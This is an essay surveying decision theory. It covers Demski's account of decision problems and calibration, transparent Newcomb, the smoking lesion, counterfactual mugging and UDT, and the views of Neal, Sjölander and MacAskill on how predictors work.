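Demski's fuller reply, in *Coherent care*, concerns what a decision problem is. Philosophers usually specify one by giving an agent's beliefs, desires and available acts. Demski calls this a decision-point and thinks it suits someone who gives advice, because the agent is already in the situation and wants to know what to do.

Someone designing an agent needs to know how the agent came to face its decision. Demski defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to acts, and a decision problem as a possibly random function that takes a decision procedure and returns a history of what happened. The problem can call the procedure at several decision-points but has no access to its code. CDT, EDT and UDT are then rival decision procedures, and we can compare how well they do on average.

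Cole Wyeth, another writer on the forum, treats the tasks as separate. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, action theory is about the best action, policy theory is about the best policy when the environment can read it, and agent theory is about how best to build an agent physically. Demski sees roughly these three as perspectives on one subject.

Demski's definition also shows when a procedure doesn't fit a problem. The problem gives the procedure certain beliefs, which may turn out to be false once the procedure acts on them. A problem is calibrated for a procedure if those beliefs match what happens. Demski thinks it is unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then blame the agent for choosing badly.

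The two main examples are transparent Newcomb and the smoking lesion. In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees that the large box is full, and Omega fills it only if the agent would leave the small box after seeing the large one full. The smoking lesion is the usual name for the smoking problem, with a lesion in place of the gene. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it.

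(Parts of Demski's discussion have the agent looking at an empty large box instead. Under this rule, what it does there has no effect on whether Omega fills the box, so it should take the small box.)

Suppose that in the smoking lesion problem, half of all people have the lesion, and that everyone with it gets cancer and nobody else does. If 80% of people with the lesion smoke and 20% of the others do, then 80% of smokers get cancer and 20% of non-smokers do. A CDT agent given these figures smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so its chance of cancer is 50%, and the 80% figure was wrong for it. An EDT agent given the same figures always abstains, so its chance of cancer is also 50%, not 20%.

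If we correct the beliefs, EDT has to evaluate an act it never performs. One of the remedies Demski suggests is to give the agent a small chance of doing each act by accident. If these accidents are unrelated to the lesion, cancer is equally likely whether the agent smokes or not, so EDT smokes, as CDT does, and their disagreement disappears. It could return if people with the lesion were more likely to smoke by accident.

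### Two kinds of calibration

Transparent Newcomb seems well defined to Demski, although an agent that takes both boxes will never face it as described. Whether the problem counts as calibrated depends on which beliefs we check. Demski gives two definitions of calibration, both for agents that have no memory and respond only to their present observation.

A problem is observation-calibrated if, whenever it gives the procedure an observation *o*, the accompanying beliefs equal the true probabilities given *o*. If *o* has a true probability of zero, the definition doesn't constrain these beliefs. It also allows Omega to ask about an observation that never occurs.

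A problem is subjective-state-calibrated if the beliefs are right across all the occasions in the problem on which the procedure is consulted with those beliefs, including occasions inside Omega's reasoning.

| Problem and rule | Beliefs given to the rule | What happens | Observation-calibrated | Subjective-state-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, takes one box | large box full | large box full | yes | yes |
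| Transparent Newcomb, takes both | large box full | large box empty | yes | no |
| Smoking lesion, CDT | 80% risk of cancer if it smokes | 50% risk | no | no |

In the second row, Omega asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The agent would take both boxes, so Omega leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so the first definition doesn't apply to its belief that the box is full. But Omega consulted a procedure that was certain the box was full, and the box was empty, so the belief is false under the second definition.

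The first definition favours UDT because it allows problems where the payoff depends on how the agent would respond to things it never sees. UDT chooses all these responses together for the best average result. An agent that updates evaluates its response as if the observation were real, so it ignores the effect that response has inside Omega's reasoning.

The second definition requires Omega to tell the imagined agent that it may be imaginary. The agent can then believe only that it seems to see a full box. Suppose it expects to take one box. The box then seems full on two occasions, once in Omega's reasoning and once in reality, and suppose the agent considers them equally likely. With the earlier prizes of $100 and $1,000, leaving the small box gains $900 if Omega is imagining the agent and loses $100 if the situation is real. The average gain is $400, so CDT takes one box after updating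 if the imagined agent cares about the real agent's money.

Demski prefers the first definition because it seems more general. Under the second, Omega can change a problem by imagining the agent, even if it ignores the answer, because the agent's beliefs must then allow for one more imaginary occasion. Superconditioning, which represents almost any change of belief as ordinary updating in a larger set of possibilities, turns essentially every problem of the second kind into one of the first. Converting problems the other way seems to require restricting what predictors can do, although Demski could imagine concluding that the two definitions are equally expressive.

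If we accept the first definition and judge rules by their average results, it follows almost immediately that UDT is optimal, because UDT picks the policy with the best average. Someone who prefers to judge acts can accept this and still ask why an agent who has already seen the full box should care about the average. Demski answers that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't put those decisions in conflict.

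In a symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and also pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. Always refusing gets the agent nothing, and always paying gets it $9,900 on either result. Always paying is better for the agent on heads and for the agent on tails, even if each cares only about its own case. CDT still refuses after updating, because paying on tails doesn't cause the agent to have been disposed to pay on heads.

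In ordinary counterfactual mugging, by contrast, paying makes things worse if the coin lands tails, so this argument doesn't require the agent to pay. Demski allows an agent to refuse in that case if it cares specifically about the world where the coin landed as it did. Demski hasn't fully worked out this suggestion, but under it, an agent that treated every fact as relevant to what it should care about would behave like one that updates on everything.

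### Where the prior comes from

Demski concedes that UDT's optimality comes with a drawback. Each observation-calibrated problem has a best procedure, but no single procedure is best in all of them. A procedure receives only its current beliefs, which may not determine what the agent should have expected beforehand.

For example, an agent with beliefs only about what happens on tails can't tell from them whether the $10,000 on heads would have gone to agents that pay, as with Omega, or to agents that refuse, as with No-mega. Any procedure that depends only on these beliefs gives the wrong answer in one of the two problems. To apply UDT, the agent also needs a prior probability for each problem.

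CDT and EDT don't need this extra information, although CDT needs information about causes. Demski considers this a small drawback for agents that have a prior anyway, as ideal agents in Bayesian models usually do. The drawback is larger if the agent can acquire concepts that its prior didn't contain. One possible solution is for the problem to supply the prior along with the updated credences.

It is also unclear which mathematical truths the prior should contain. In the case of the digit of pi, the answer determines whether the agent pays. Calibration doesn't settle the question, because the digit is the same in every run, so a probability of one half never matches the true frequency. The choice has to rest on something else, such as what the agent could have computed before Omega asked.

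### Advice for agents who don't know themselves

Lewis rejected a requirement much like calibration. In a passage that Demski quotes, Lewis accepts that the tickle defence shows a fully rational agent, which knows its own mind, can't face a Newcomb problem. But he thinks decision theory should also guide "the partly rational agent". On this view, a smoker who can't tell whether the lesion is influencing them still needs advice, so a theory shouldn't exclude that smoker from the problem.

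Demski thinks this makes sense for an adviser but not for a designer, who has no reason to build ignorance into an agent. Demski admits that real agents can be badly mistaken, but would accept only conditions under which an agent can learn as a replacement for calibration, since an agent that can't inspect its own beliefs can still learn how it behaves. Huttegger also supports the tickle defence in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, arguing that a suitable process of deliberation can break the correlation between the act and the state of the world.

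The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a lesion that this kind of self-knowledge wouldn't reveal. Everyone wants to smoke and has the same beliefs about smoking and cancer, so the lesion can influence smoking only through people's decision rule, and noticing an urge to smoke is no evidence of having it. Neal thinks they should smoke. EDT seems to imply that they should abstain, but also that they should pay a small sum for a test that shows whether they have the lesion, and then smoke whatever the result. Neal finds this clearly irrational. Arif Ahmed rejects the same argument about Newcomb's problem, because once the agent has the information, its act is no longer evidence about what it has learned.

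Neal's case can't be calibrated in Demski's sense, because putting a rule into the problem means choosing the rule, and in Neal's story the lesion partly determines it. Lewis would still want a theory to cover this case. Neal also argues that Newcomb's problem needs people who reason differently from one another, because if everyone were perfectly rational, they would choose alike and predicting them would be trivial.

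### When the prediction responds to the rule

Neal and Sjölander (2026) both conclude that the best choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could make everyone follow one decision theory, perhaps through education, and wants the highest average payoff.

Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Sjölander assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the population, that EDT takes one box and CDT takes both, and that rules leading to the same act are equally likely to lead to the same prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. The change gains *x* and loses Δ*z* on average, so CDT does better if

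Δ < *x*/*z*.

With the usual prizes, the threshold is 0.001. If the rule completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT does better. If the rule has no effect on it, Δ is 0 and CDT does better.

EDT uses the same threshold but takes one box if a two-boxing prediction is more common among two-boxers than among one-boxers by more than *x*/*z*. Suppose a predictor uses only age and education and is right 99% of the time about each group. The difference is then 0.98, so EDT takes one box. But changing people's decision theory doesn't change their age or education, so Δ is 0. A predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine which rule does better.

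Demski could object that this comparison is unfair to EDT. Once everyone follows EDT, everyone takes one box, and the predictor is no longer right 99% of the time. The beliefs that led EDT agents to take one box were true only of the old population. An updateless agent that evaluates its rule by intervention avoids this problem because it uses Δ, so it takes one box exactly when that is better by Sjölander's standard.

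In the smoking lesion, Sjölander assumes that the rule affects people's utility only through what they do, in which case CDT does at least as well as EDT. Sjölander notes that the lesion can influence smoking only if some people follow neither theory, and the presence of such people also makes the problem miscalibrated for CDT.

Neal asks what an individual should do, and distinguishes two ways of predicting. In one, the predictor sorts people into categories, such as a town's residents of Norwegian or Italian descent, and records how often each group takes one box. Neal thinks you should then take both boxes, because any connection between your choice and the prediction comes from causes you can't change.

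To support this, Neal describes a predictor that makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what most people in the population do. You know that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, and you consider these equally likely. If you see yourself as typical, taking one box makes you 80% confident that the majority does the same and that the opaque box is full, so EDT recommends taking one box. But the box is either full for everyone or empty for everyone, so within any one population, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

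The other method is to simulate your thoughts in detail, which Neal thinks is the only way to achieve nearly perfect accuracy. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real participant. Suppose that you give each a credence of one half and care about the real participant's money in either case. Under CDT, taking one box instead of two is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

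You should take one box if your credence that you are the simulation is above about 0.1%. If you are sure that a simulation couldn't be conscious, Neal would treat a prediction made by simulation like one based on categories, and you should take both boxes.

The best policy may also be random. If the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice, Neal calculates that the best policy is to take both boxes about one time in 6,000, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Sjölander likewise finds that a random policy can be best if the probability of being predicted to take both boxes depends on how often the policy does so.

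The two conditions can conflict. Suppose a predictor reads your decision rule from your brain activity without creating anything conscious. Δ may then be close to 1, so Sjölander's policy-maker would want people to take one box. Neal would tell you to take both, since you know you aren't a simulation. Someone who wants to reconcile the two views can say that Sjölander has ranked rules and Neal has ranked acts, but you still have to decide how many boxes to take.

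### What each side needs from "if"

The reconciling view needs two conditionals. "If the agent took both boxes" holds fixed what the agent has seen and what Omega predicted, while "if the agent had a policy of taking both" lets these change. Both conditionals may be meaningful, but an agent that uses the first to choose will take both boxes, and so has the policy of taking both. Unless something binds it, it can't also have the policy that does best under the second.

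Anyone who thinks the first conditional should guide choice has to make sense of an agent that takes both boxes while the large one stays full. With a perfect predictor, this case has a prior probability of zero, so they have to suppose, counterfactually, that the agent departs from its rule once and the prediction stays the same.

An updateless theorist needs a conditional that takes a whole rule as its input. Demski supplies one by defining what would happen if the agent followed a rule as whatever the problem returns when given that rule. But whoever writes down the problem has to specify which events in the world count as consulting the rule, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each of our answers if the sign means the same there as here, but the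 same answers in a different notation if the sign's meaning is reversed. MacAskill thinks that whether a predictor has run your algorithm also depends on how one interprets its outputs.

Whoever writes the problem also has to specify what changes along with the rule. In the story of the boisterous and reserved families, inserting a rule of dancing might leave the agent's family unchanged, or it might mean choosing an agent from a family of dancers. The definition allows either interpretation, and an agent inside the problem can distinguish them only if its prior already does.
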